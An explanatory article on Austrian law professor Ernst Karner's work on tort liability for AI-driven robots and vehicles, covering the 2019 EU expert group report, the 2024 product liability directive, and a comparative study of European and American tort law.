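# Ernst Karner on tort liability for artificial intelligence in European law

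## Who is Ernst Karner, and which liability rules does his work concern?

Ernst Karner is an Austrian professor of civil law at the University of Vienna. His field is tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm, independent of any contract between them. Most of his work deals with Austrian law and comparisons between European countries. Since 2018 he has also written about who should pay when a robot or other artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone. He sat on the expert group that reported to the European Commission on that subject in 2019.

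Tort law developed around human conduct. If a cyclist knocks someone over, a court can ask whether the cyclist took enough care. If a self-driving vehicle does so, it may be that nobody was careless, or the careless person may be a programmer whom the victim cannot identify and whose work she cannot inspect. Lawyers disagree about how well the existing rules handle such cases, and who should bear the loss when the rules are inadequate.

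### Career

Karner was born in Vienna in 1969 and took his doctorate there in 1997. He completed his habilitation, the further qualification for a professorship, in 2004 with a thesis on when a buyer in good faith becomes the owner of goods that the seller had no right to sell. He became a full professor in 2011, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016). His list of lectures, *Vorträge* (2025), dates his inaugural lecture, on human rights and the protection of personality in private law, to 27 May 2013.

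For about a decade, as interim director from 2014 and director from 2015, he also ran the Institute for European Tort Law, a joint body of the University of Graz and the Austrian Academy of Sciences. In 2016 he took over a sister body, the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL), an independent association. The two bodies hold a yearly conference in Vienna and produce the *European Tort Law Yearbook*, which collects the year's court decisions and statutes country by country. The programme of ECTIL's *25th Annual Conference on European Tort Law* (2026) lists reports from 30 jurisdictions and one on EU law. Karner and the Graz professor Barbara Steininger edited the twelve yearbooks for 2013 to 2024. He is also an editor of the *Journal of European Tort Law*, which its publisher, De Gruyter Brill, describes as the first law review devoted to the subject.

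Some biographies still call Karner the institute's director, but they are out of date. Steininger served as acting director for four months in 2025, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Barbara C. Steininger*, and Gregor Christandl of the University of Graz became interim director in December 2025, so Karner's term seems to have ended that year. The institute's staff page no longer lists him, but the University of Vienna still listed him on its civil law staff in 2026. His position at ECTIL is less clear. Statistics Austria's *European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL)*, an undated directory entry, lists him as director, but it may be old.

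Three of Karner's earlier subjects are relevant to his work on AI. His first book, in 1999, dealt with non-pecuniary loss after bodily injury, which is harm, such as pain, that has no market price. In 2009 he published an article on the function of the burden of proof in tort law, and he returned to the topic in 2024. In November 2017 he lectured in the United States on how different countries compensate traffic accident victims, and the *Wake Forest Law Review* published the result in 2018. Cars are a familiar example of a machine whose keeper is liable without having done anything wrong, so traffic law is a model he can use for robots.

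### The writing on AI

AI is a small part of Karner's output. His *Publikationen* (2025), which lists his publications to December 2025, has 204 entries. Judging by their titles, seven concern AI or robots and eight concern trees and woodland. Counting titles is a crude measure, since the entries range from notes of a page or two on single court decisions to a co-edited volume of 1,543 pages, and one of the seven AI entries is a chapter of 112 pages. Still, Karner is a general tort lawyer who turned to AI fairly late and applied his existing methods to it.

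The start has a precise date. On 12 April 2018 Karner spoke at a conference in Münster, Germany, on "Liability for Robotics", the first lecture on the subject in his list. Two days later the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* printed his article on law and technology. The texts, in order, are:

- "Das Recht im Wettlauf mit der Technologie" ("The law in a race with technology"), the newspaper article of 14 April 2018.
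- "Liability for Robotics" (2019), an eight-page chapter with the same title as the Münster lecture.
- *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from here on "the 2019 report", a collective work by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies that Karner does not include among his own publications.
- "Liability for Medical Robots and Autonomous Medical Devices" (2020), a chapter in a volume for his teacher's generation's leading tort scholar in Vienna, Helmut Koziol.
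- Geistfeld, Karner and Koch's *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from here on "the comparative study", which the three completed in 2020 and first published online in 2021.
- "Liability for Autonomous Systems", an article on existing rules and EU reform proposals that appeared in Czech in 2023 and in Italian in 2024.

Karner and Bernhard Koch wrote the European part of the comparative study, and Mark Geistfeld of New York University wrote the American part. Three of Karner's seven AI entries are for the book that contains the study: the volume itself, which he co-edited, the summary and the European overview. He gave his last listed lecture on AI in Milan on 5 March 2024, under almost the same title as the Czech and Italian article.

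### One accident, four kinds of claim

Suppose a supermarket in Vienna delivers groceries with small wheeled robots that steer themselves along the pavement. It bought the robots from a manufacturer, and one of its employees watches a dozen of them on a screen and can stop any of them. A robot swerves and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her hip. She has no contract with anyone involved, so she needs a claim in tort.

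Whichever claim she brings, she must show that she suffered harm and link it to something the defendant is legally responsible for. She can easily show that the robot hit her if anyone saw it. The forms of liability differ in what else she must prove and whom she can sue.

Fault liability depends on the defendant having acted intentionally or without due care. The pedestrian can bring such a claim against anyone whose carelessness led to the accident, which might be the supermarket for skipping maintenance, the employee for looking away from the screen, or the manufacturer for testing the software badly. Ordinarily she must prove what a careful person would have done, that the defendant did less, and that proper care would have prevented her injury. The last is often the hardest to prove, because skipped maintenance does not support her claim if the robot would have swerved anyway. If everyone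 took reasonable care and the robot still went wrong, the claim fails, because a robot is not a legal person and cannot be at fault.

Under strict liability, she does not have to prove carelessness. A person who keeps a dangerous thing, such as a car, is liable when the specific risk it poses results in harm. She would have to prove that the robot belongs to a class of things covered by such a rule and that its particular danger caused her injury. The defendant is whoever the rule makes responsible, usually the keeper. He may have defences, for example that the accident was unavoidable or that she contributed to it.

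Austrian law already has such a rule for self-driving cars. The University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures* explains that the statute on road and railway accidents makes the vehicle owner liable even if an AI system was steering. It contrasts this with a wrong cancer diagnosis by an AI system, where it is still unsettled which rule applies. The delivery robot falls between these two cases. It moves among people as a car does, but it is light and travels at walking pace, so a statute written for motor vehicles may not cover it. If that statute does not, and no other strict rule applies, the pedestrian has to find someone who was at fault.

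Vicarious liability is the liability of one person (the principal) for harm done by a helper (the auxiliary). Here, the supermarket may be liable for harm done by the employee at the screen. The pedestrian would typically have to prove that the employee was working for the supermarket, was doing its work at the time, and behaved carelessly. The other requirements vary considerably between countries. A French employer is generally liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. A German employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care. In Austria, outside a contract, the principal is liable only for a helper who was unfit for the task or whom the principal knew to be dangerous.

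All of this depends on there being a human helper. If the supermarket had sent a boy on a bicycle, the pedestrian could at least have tried to hold the supermarket responsible for how he rode. If the robot made the delivery alone and the employee did nothing wrong, she cannot point to any human helper's conduct. One of the main disputes in the later debate is whether the law should treat the machine like a helper.

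Product liability makes a producer liable, without proof of fault, for harm caused by a defective product. The pedestrian can claim against the manufacturer and, in some cases, an importer. She must prove her damage, a defect, and the causal link between the two. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A single bad swerve does not always meet that test, since even a well-made robot may occasionally hit somebody. She may need an expert to show that the software handled an ordinary situation badly, or that a comparable robot would have stopped. Under the EU rules of 1985, the manufacturer can, in most countries, defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

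Those rules are now changing. A new directive, which expressly counts software as a product, entered into force on 8 December 2024. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and products placed on the market before that date remain under the old rules. So if the manufacturer put this robot on the market in 2025, the old rules would govern the pedestrian's claim even if the accident happened in 2028.

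She can sue both the supermarket for fault and the manufacturer for a defect, and leave them to settle afterwards how to divide the damages. She cannot be compensated twice for the same hip injury.

### What happens when nobody knows why the robot swerved

The outcome of a lawsuit over a robot may depend more on evidence than on the choice of claim. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the court cannot establish a fact. The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be before it treats a fact as established.

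Suppose the pedestrian sues the supermarket for neglecting a sensor. The robot has overwritten its records, and after hearing an expert, the court thinks it 60 per cent likely that the dirty sensor caused the swerve. In Ireland she has proved causation, because a fact need only be more likely than not. Austrian courts ordinarily require a high probability, and German courts require something close to practical certainty, so in either country she would normally fail to prove causation and lose, because she bears the burden of proof.

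If the burden were reversed and everything else stayed the same, the Austrian court would require the supermarket to prove that the sensor did not cause the accident. The supermarket would lose on the same evidence, because the probability that the sensor did not cause it is only 40 per cent, far below the high probability the court requires. The burden matters most where the standard of proof is high, because a higher standard leaves the fact unproved in more cases, and the burden decides all of those cases.

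Lawmakers can therefore help victims without imposing strict liability. They can shift the burden of proof, lower the standard of proof, or let courts infer a fact from the usual course of events unless the defendant shows that something unusual happened. They can also make the defendant hand over records, which would help the pedestrian because only the supermarket and the manufacturer have the robot's data. Each measure helps only with the fact it covers. If the law presumes that the supermarket was careless, for example, the pedestrian must still prove that the carelessness caused the fall.

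### Why the answer depends on the country

The EU has no general tort law. *EU Tort Law*, a teaching text from the University of Trieste, describes the field as mainly national and notes that no EU treaty provision gives the Union unlimited power over it. The EU has instead legislated for particular sectors, of which product liability is the most important for robots. Outside these sectors the member states keep their own rules, as Inside Privacy pointed out in its account of the 2019 report. National law therefore governs fault, vicarious liability and most strict liability, which make up most of what the pedestrian would need against the supermarket.

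EU law determines which country's tort law applies, generally that of the country where the harm occurs. The liability rules therefore change when a robot crosses the Rhine from Kehl, in Germany, to Strasbourg, in France. In France, the person in control of a thing is generally liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault. Germany has no such general rule, so a victim in Kehl has to rely on a specific statute or prove that someone was careless.

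*EU Law as a Force for Harmonisation of the Law of Tort* (Giliker, 2026) examines the open question of whether the EU's piecemeal legislation has harmonised national laws or whether national differences prevail despite it. Product liability partly supports both views. Every member state must make the producer liable for defects, but the standard of proof and compensation for pain are still set by national law. Two pedestrians who suffer the same hip fracture from the same defective model of robot can therefore receive quite different sums in Vienna and Warsaw.

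## What did the 2019 EU expert group recommend for harm caused by AI?

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 and split it into two "formations". One dealt with the 1985 directive on product liability. The other, the New Technologies Formation, included Karner and wrote the 2019 report. The Commission asked this formation whether existing liability rules suited AI, advanced robotics, networked devices and cybersecurity problems, and what should change if they did not. It could propose new rules at national or EU level, but only on liability outside contract. Its task did not include safety regulation or technical standards.

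The formation had 16 members, including Karner's later co-author Bernhard Koch. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It examined six use cases with help from technical specialists: self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones.

No passage of the report is attributed to an individual member, so readers can't tell from it which ideas were Karner's. Several footnotes quote national statutes from a collection he co-edited, but any of the 16 members could have used it.

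### Where existing law falls short

The experts found that every member state already gives victims at least basic protection, but they worried that some claims that deserve to succeed would fail because of how the technology works. If a smoke detector fails to sound, an expert can see bad wiring, but finding a software error requires analysing the code. If the software has been updated, the victim must also find out whether the error was there from the start or was introduced later, perhaps by another company, before she knows whom to sue. And when a system has kept learning after its release, a harmful decision may not result from any mistake by its developer.

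As a result, the loss may stay with someone who neither controlled the risk nor profited from it, or a lawsuit may cost more than it is worth. A victim may also receive less compensation than if a human had done the same job. This would violate the principle of functional equivalence, which holds that using a machine instead of a human helper should not leave victims worse off.

The experts rejected a single rule for all technologies (finding 4). They proposed changes to several forms of liability, and a victim could claim under more than one of them.

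### Strict liability for the operator

The experts' boldest proposal, in findings 9 to 12, was that whoever operates a technology that may typically cause significant harm should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if nobody was careless. They reasoned that if the law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable, the victim of a comparably dangerous robot should have the same kind of claim as a matter of equal treatment. The novelty of a technology does not alone justify strict liability.

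Whether harm is "significant" depends on how often it is likely to happen and how bad it would be. For the time being, the experts mainly had in mind machines that move in public spaces. They treated a certain minimum weight and speed as signs of sufficient danger but gave no figure for either. They named delivery robots as candidates for strict liability, so the supermarket's robot in Vienna would probably qualify. Smart home appliances usually would not, and the experts doubted that strict liability suited surgical robots or fixed industrial robots. Few people come near those machines, and those who do have other protection, such as a patient's contract with the hospital or a worker's accident scheme.

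Illustration 6 in the report applies the rule to a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory. Its sensors fail, and it leaves its path, drives out of the building and hits a passer-by on the street. If nobody at the factory was careless, the passer-by faces the same gaps in existing law as the pedestrian in Vienna. Under findings 9 and 10, he would only have to show that his injury resulted from the risk of operating the robot. The company running the factory would pay because it decides how to use the robot and profits from it. It could then try to recover the money from the producer of the sensors.

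The experts debated at length who should bear this liability. Once technical failures cause most accidents, the producer is best placed to prevent them. But the owner still decides when and where to use the machine, and a liable producer would pass on its insurance costs in the price anyway. The experts chose a more flexible term, the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. Control can range from switching the machine on to setting its tasks.

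A machine can have two operators. In Illustration 7, the private owner of a self-driving car is the frontend operator because she decides when to use it and where to go. The producer or another company is the backend operator because it supplies navigation from the cloud, updates the maps and driving software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. Finding 11 puts strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risk. Who benefits more does not affect this choice, because benefit is too hard to measure.

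It is not clear from the illustration who that is. For highly automated cars, the experts suggested that lawmakers could name the company that runs the system and registers the car. That company would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. The supermarket seems to have more control over the delivery robot, since it assigns the deliveries and its employee can stop the robot. The answer would probably change if the manufacturer steered the whole fleet from its own servers and the supermarket only loaded the groceries.

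Finding 12 concerns defences. Some traffic statutes excuse a car's keeper if the accident was unavoidable, an exception that assumes a human driver. The experts wanted lawmakers to reconsider such exceptions.

### Producers, careful operators and robot helpers

Findings 13 to 15 extend the producer's liability to digital products and to defects that appear after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, whether a product is defective depends on its condition when the producer put it into circulation. That rule suits products that stay the same after the sale better than robots that receive new software every month. The experts wanted the producer to remain liable for as long as it controls the updates. It would be liable for defects caused by a bad update or by its failure to supply an update it had a duty to provide. If the victim has proved that the technology harmed her, but proving a defect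 would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for her, the producer should have to prove that there was none.

Finding 14 also rejects the development risk defence, which protects producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. In the explanation below the finding, however, the experts would remove the defence only where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. A self-learning system would nearly always meet that condition, so the difference matters little for AI, but it could matter for simpler digital products.

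Fault liability would continue alongside these strict rules. Operators must choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it (finding 16). A retailer that keeps its delivery drones flying in a foreseeable storm is at fault if one falls on somebody, even if it is also strictly liable. The fault claim is still useful to the victim because strict liability statutes often cap damages. Producers must design and describe their products so that operators can fulfil these duties, and must keep monitoring the products after the sale (finding 17).

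Findings 18 and 19 apply functional equivalence to machines that do a human helper's work. If a hospital uses a surgical robot with all possible care and the robot injures a patient through a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, the experts thought the hospital should be liable to the same extent as it would be for a surgeon's comparable mistake.

Vicarious liability normally requires misconduct by the helper, but a robot cannot be careless. The experts discussed what standard to measure a robot's performance against and reached no final conclusion. They found it most convincing to start with the human standard, so a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made counts as misconduct. Once robots do better than surgeons, a court should compare the robot with others on the market. If its cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the court has to ask whether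 the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine. At that point the rule is very close to ordinary fault liability.

Under Finding 18, the limits of each country's rules on liability for human helpers would also apply to AI. The pedestrian in Vienna would gain little from the finding because the Austrian rule is narrow.

### Missing records and unknown causes

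Digital machines are hard to understand, but they can record what they do. Under findings 20 to 23, producers would have to build in logging if the records are typically essential for explaining an accident and the cost and effect on privacy are proportionate. A self-driving car should keep such records, but a talking doll should not, because it would have to record children's conversations.

If the records are missing, or the victim cannot reasonably get access to them, the court should presume whatever they would have helped the victim prove. In one illustration, two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should go first. One owner refuses to release her car's data, so the court presumes that her car signalled it would give way but drove on anyway, though she can still disprove this. If her car never recorded the data, she can pass the loss on to its producer.

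A breach of safety rules would also shift the burden of proof if the rules were meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred (finding 24). The experts decided against a matching presumption in favour of companies that comply, because the technology changes faster than the rules.

In general, the victim would still have to prove causation (finding 25). Finding 26 lists factors that may justify easing that burden, including how far anyone can reconstruct what happened inside the system and how serious the harm is. The report's example is a retailer's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian for unknown reasons. Say there is a 35 per cent chance that the retailer missed an update, a 30 per cent chance that its employee overloaded the robot, and a 35 per cent chance that a hacker, some teenagers or a falling roof tile caused the accident. No single cause is likely enough, but the two attributable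 to the retailer add up to 65 per cent. The retailer should then have to prove that neither caused the accident. Finding 27 allows a similar reversal of the burden of proving fault where the victim faces disproportionate difficulty or cost.

### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), two private lawyers in Pisa, welcome much of the group's analysis of existing law but find many of its solutions unworkable. They object above all to the risk threshold. They argue that if strict liability applies to "significant" harm, an operator cannot know whether it applies to him until a judge decides. If lawmakers instead list the machines subject to strict liability, the threshold becomes unnecessary.

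The report gives no figures, which supports the objection. But the experts were advising lawmakers, and a parliament that draws up a list still needs a reason to include delivery robots, such as a danger comparable to that of a car. The objection is strongest against a statute that copies finding 9 and leaves the rest to the courts.

Bertolini and Episcopo also see no reason to focus on public spaces. A smart home device can set a house on fire and kill guests who never accepted the risk. The experts' argument that people indoors have other protection is weak for these guests. Some countries, including Germany and Austria, let guests rely on their host's contract, but this is not a general solution. The critics seem right that the place of the accident is a poor test. They add that a test based on movement overlooks software without a body, such as trading algorithms and diagnostic programs.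 The trading example is weak, because strict liability rarely covers purely financial loss from any source. But a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient as badly as a robot can, and weight and speed don't help in assessing that danger.

Critics also argue that operator liability gives the victim more people to sue when she needs one obvious defendant. After a crash, they say, she might face the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver. This is somewhat overstated, because finding 11 makes only one operator strictly liable, and findings 6 and 31 deal with how to divide the loss where a producer is liable too. But before she sues, the victim must work out which operator had more control, which a pedestrian can hardly know.

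The objection about logs is harder to answer. A company can avoid the presumption by handing over all its data, even if the victim cannot afford an engineer to interpret it. Small claims would never reach a court. The experts wanted the data in readable form, and findings 15, 26 and 27 offer further help when proof is too difficult or expensive. But that help depends on how a judge assesses the individual case, and the victim has to decide whether to risk the costs of suing before she knows that assessment.

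The critics propose a separate strict liability rule for each class of technology that needs one, applied to the person who benefits from the technology and controls its risks. Finding 10 defines an operator in nearly the same way. The critics also disagree with finding 8, because they would not rule out legal personality for machines altogether, but much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to write one general rule or many specific ones.

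### What the EU has adopted

So far the EU has legislated mainly on producers' liability. In October 2024 the European Parliament and Council adopted the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It follows finding 13 in treating software as a product, whether or not the software comes inside a machine. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under the preamble.

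The directive largely follows finding 14 on later defects. If the manufacturer launches the delivery robot in 2027 and an update in 2029 makes it swerve, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by proving that the robot was sound when it came onto the market. The same applies if the manufacturer does not supply an update that the robot needs to stay safe. Here the directive seems to go further than the experts, who would hold the manufacturer liable only if it had a duty to supply the update. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can supply updates has control of the product.

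The pedestrian would also get help with evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which partly addresses the objection that logs are unreadable. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes a defect.

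This duty covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. The directive does not impose a general duty to log data or create a presumption for records that never existed, so on this point it gives victims less help than findings 20 to 22. If the robot has overwritten its data, the pedestrian has to rely on other presumptions. The court must presume a defect if the robot breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Veering into someone on an empty pavement may well count as an obvious malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

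In technically complex cases, the court also presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the pedestrian finds it excessively difficult to prove her case despite disclosure and shows that what she alleges is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The articles do not define "likely", so courts used to a high standard of proof may require stronger evidence than others.

The European Parliament and Council departed most clearly from the experts by keeping the development risk defence, although a manufacturer that controlled the product after launch can no longer rely only on the scientific knowledge available at launch. Countries that already exclude the defence may continue to do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Other countries may exclude it only for specific categories of products and in the public interest.

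The directive leaves the operator's liability to national law, so it does not make the supermarket liable as the robot's operator. The supermarket would count as a manufacturer only in special cases, for example if it had developed the robot for its own use. A separate Commission proposal on fault liability for AI never became law.

### The start date and Austria's delay

The directive applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 introduced this wording, which leaves no gap or overlap between the old rules and the new ones.

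The German government's February bill to modernise product liability law described the reform as the first comprehensive one since 1989 (Bundesregierung 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The parliamentary vote was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the bill passed that week, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

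Austria will almost certainly miss the 9 December deadline. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, public consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament. The last regular sitting of the year is on 11 December, and APA-OTS's preview of it, *Parlament* (2026), does not mention product liability.

The delay could affect victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a manufacturer launches a robot in mid-December and it injures someone in Vienna, the victim may have to rely on the old Austrian statute. Judges can interpret that statute in line with the directive only as far as the statute's wording allows. Someone injured by the same robot in Munich could use the new rules.

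## What did the comparison of European and American tort law find?

The comparative study describes existing rules, whereas the 2019 experts recommended new ones. The European Commission's justice department commissioned it in spring 2020, and the three authors finished it that November. Geistfeld and colleagues were asked to outline how tort law in the EU would deal with AI, using selected countries and three agreed use cases: self-driving vehicles, self-steering mowers and combine harvesters, and drones. Because the United States leads in AI, the Commission also wanted an account of American law, which Geistfeld wrote.

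The comparison left out the national statutes that implement the product liability directive, so its European findings concern only other claims. A victim who loses all of those may still win against the producer under the omitted statutes. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the authors feared that some victims of AI would receive too little compensation or none. They also expected the same accident to lead to different results in different member states.

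### Causation

Karner and Koch thought much of the difficulty lay in proving what caused the harm. The more independently an AI system behaves, the harder it is to find human conduct that led to the accident. An engineer's reconstruction of the accident may also fail to convince a court.

In an example from the European Commission, a company sends self-steering robots to clean a city's streets. One robot fails to distinguish a colourful pushchair from a similarly patterned advertising banner behind it, hits the pushchair and injures the baby. The vision software may have made an error. Its supplier may have failed to offer an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee monitoring the robots may have been inattentive, or somebody may have tampered with the sensors. With the robot's logs, an expert could perhaps rule out tampering, but probably could not trace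 the collision to a particular mistake.

How much this weakens the family's case depends on the kind of claim. If they sue for fault, they must link the injury to a careless act or omission by the defendant. Under strict liability, they would only have to link it to the robot's operation, which passers-by saw.

Courts in several countries accept prima facie evidence, for example inferring that a driver was careless because the car left a straight, dry road. Karner and Koch doubted that this would help early victims of AI, because courts first need experience of how such accidents typically happen, and nobody yet knows what usually causes a cleaning robot to hit a pushchair.

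Sometimes the evidence leaves two possible causes. Suppose the software supplier and the cleaning company were both careless, and either mistake could have caused the collision. Austrian and German law can make each of them liable for the whole loss. If one of the two possible causes is bad luck, the claim normally fails in Germany, but the Austrian Supreme Court allowed partial compensation in such a situation in a 1995 case about an injury at birth. Czech law expressly covers particularly dangerous operations. If such an operation greatly increased the danger but other causes are possible, the operator pays in proportion to the probability that the operation caused the harm.

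### Fault liability

Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues divide European countries into three groups according to who must prove fault. The claimant must normally prove it in Austria and in most of the larger countries, including Germany, France and Italy. Other countries, such as Hungary, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, generally presume fault and leave the defendant to disprove it. In the third group, the courts decide case by case. Swedish law comes close to this approach, since judges have no general statutory rule and may consider which party could more easily have secured the evidence.

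A presumption of fault helps victims less than it seems to. Under § 2911 of the Czech civil code, the court presumes negligence only after the victim has shown that the defendant caused the harm by breaching a statutory duty. The parents of the injured baby would still need to identify something the cleaning company did wrong, in practice a mistake in how it chose, supervised or maintained the robots, and there may not have been one. Detailed safety rules would make their task easier, because a missed mandatory inspection is easier to prove than a general lack of care.

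National laws also define fault differently and attach different consequences to it. Some courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, while others give more weight to the individual defendant's abilities. In Austria, a defendant who was only slightly negligent generally does not have to pay for lost profit.

These problems need not arise if a person makes the final decision. If a doctor follows an AI system's wrong diagnosis, a court can compare the doctor's conduct with good medical practice, and the patient does not have to explain why the system made its mistake. The European Commission therefore did not count such cases as part of the problem. This may be too optimistic, since a doctor who reasonably trusted a reliable system was not careless, and the patient would then have to look for fault elsewhere.

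### Vicarious liability

The European countries also disagree on when someone is liable for a helper's conduct. Karner and Koch list seven kinds of difference, including whose conduct counts, in what context, and whether the victim can also sue the helper. They ask whether courts could apply these rules to AI by analogy. Doing so would have different effects in different countries, as two provisions on helpers outside a contract show.

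Under § 831 of the German civil code, the helper must have harmed the victim unlawfully but need not have been at fault, which makes an analogy with robots easier. But the principal could still avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. A supermarket could do the same if it had bought a well-tested delivery robot and maintained it properly. The victim would gain little more than a presumption that the supermarket was careless.

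Under the narrower Austrian rule, § 1315 of the civil code, liability depends mainly on whether the helper was unfit for the task, and one mistake does not usually make a competent person unfit. By analogy, a robot that swerves once in 50,000 deliveries is probably fit for its work, so the pedestrian it hits would have no claim under this rule. A robot that regularly mistakes pedestrians for shadows would be unfit, but the pedestrian could then probably also prove that the supermarket should have stopped using it.

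In France the employee must normally have been at fault, so the analogy is harder to draw. It is also less necessary, because French victims can usually rely on the rule about liability for things.

### Strict liability

Germany and Austria impose strict liability mainly through separate statutes for particular dangers, such as cars, railways and aircraft. If no statute covers a new machine, German courts will not create a new form of strict liability, but Austrian courts sometimes extend an existing statute by analogy.

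Some countries also have a general clause that can cover machines nobody foresaw when parliament passed it. § 2925 of the Czech civil code makes the operator of a particularly dangerous enterprise or facility liable without fault. An operation is particularly dangerous if even proper care cannot reasonably exclude the possibility of serious damage. Article 2050 of the Italian civil code covers activities that are dangerous by nature or because of the means used. An Italian defendant can escape liability by proving he took all suitable measures to prevent the harm, so the article lies between fault and strict liability. In either country, a court would have to decide whether a particular AI system was dangerous enough.

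The French rule on liability for things, Article 1242 of the civil code, is the broadest because the thing does not have to be dangerous or defective. Belgium's new tort rules, in force since 1 January 2025, make the keeper liable without fault only if the thing was defective.

Strict liability statutes may cap damages, exclude certain kinds of loss, or excuse the defendant if an outside event caused the accident. In many countries, the victim can try to recover losses the statute does not cover through a fault-based claim.

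### Self-driving vehicles

Of the three use cases, vehicles show most clearly how much liability depends on older law. Suppose a driverless car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb while looking at her phone. The owner had maintained the car properly and had no reason to doubt its safety.

In Germany and Austria, the pedestrian can claim from the car's keeper, usually the person who runs it at his own expense. She does not have to show why the car failed, and a software fault does not excuse the keeper. German law excuses him only for force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside. The Austrian defence for unavoidable accidents expressly excludes defects in the vehicle and failures of its mechanisms.

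In France she would only have to show that the vehicle was involved in the accident. In Italy, the driver can normally avoid liability by proving that he did everything possible to prevent the harm, but not if a defect in the car's construction or maintenance caused it. The owner is also liable for such defects. Ireland and Malta have no comparable strict rule for traffic accidents, so the pedestrian must prove that somebody was careless. Of all these victims, those in Ireland and Malta lose most from the change to automated driving, because a driverless car has no driver to blame.

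German and Austrian courts would reduce the pedestrian's damages because her phone use contributed to the accident. A French court would fully compensate her for her injuries unless her behaviour was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. Pedestrians rarely lose compensation under this rule.

The people inside the car are often less well protected than those outside it. German strict liability does not cover someone who was helping to operate the vehicle, such as its driver. A person who just sits in a driverless car looks more like a passenger, and passengers can claim. But if he is also the keeper, he would be claiming against himself, so he has to claim against the manufacturer instead. Sweden avoids this problem because its compulsory traffic insurance pays for injuries to everyone in the car, including the driver, whoever was at fault.

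The statutes are harder to apply to hacking. If a thief takes a car without the keeper's permission, German and Austrian law generally make the thief liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper carelessly made the theft possible. A hacker who steers the car from another country may count as a thief for this purpose. If so, an injured pedestrian has a claim against someone she will probably never find, and whether she can also claim from the keeper may depend on whether the keeper had installed the latest security update.

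Apart from such cases, automation changes little for pedestrians in countries that already hold keepers strictly liable. Compulsory insurance also gives them a direct claim against the keeper's insurer. The European Commission found no reason to change the EU's motor insurance rules for self-driving vehicles when it last evaluated them, though it must report on the matter again by December 2030. In Britain, by contrast, a 2018 act makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

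### Mowers and harvesters

A robotic lawnmower is a harder case because it is not a motor vehicle under the traffic statutes. If one passes through a gap in the hedge and cuts the foot of a child playing next door, the child's family in Germany would have to prove that the owner was careless, for instance because he knew about the gap. Czech law comes closer to helping the family, because when a thing causes harm by itself, the person who should have supervised it is liable unless he proves that he supervised it properly.

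In France the family would sue the mower's keeper and would not need to prove carelessness. French courts define the keeper as the person who has the use, direction and control of a thing. That is normally the owner, but the definition could be hard to apply if the manufacturer controls the mower through its software. The courts have sometimes distinguished between control over how a thing is used and control over its internal structure, and have held the manufacturer responsible for the internal structure. The owner of an AI-controlled mower would have good reason to rely on this distinction.

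A combine harvester weighs many tonnes and can kill, but German strict liability for vehicles may not cover the harm it causes. The statute generally excludes vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, which includes some harvesters. Even a faster one may fall outside the statute while it is harvesting in a field. In 2015 the German Federal Court of Justice rejected a strict liability claim after a machine lost a metal part on a meadow and the part damaged another farm machine, because the danger came from farm work, not traffic.

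The French rule on things does not depend on such distinctions, though a traffic claim may replace it if the harvester counts as a vehicle involved in a traffic accident. Under a general clause like the Czech one, a court could consider directly the danger of a heavy, driverless machine with rotating blades.

In 2021, after Karner and Koch had finished their work, the German parliament narrowed one of these gaps by removing the speed exception for motor vehicles with an autonomous driving function while they are driving themselves. A slow driverless shuttle bus is now subject to strict liability. It is less clear whether a delivery robot on the pavement counts as such a vehicle. The exception still applies to a slow harvester with a human driver, although the machine is just as heavy.

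Since December 2023, EU law has also required motor insurance only for accidents in which the vehicle was being used as a means of transport. The requirement covers a harvester driving to a field, but perhaps not one that runs over a walker while cutting wheat. The farmer may still be liable for that accident, but his motor insurer may not have to pay unless national law or the policy requires it.

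### Drones

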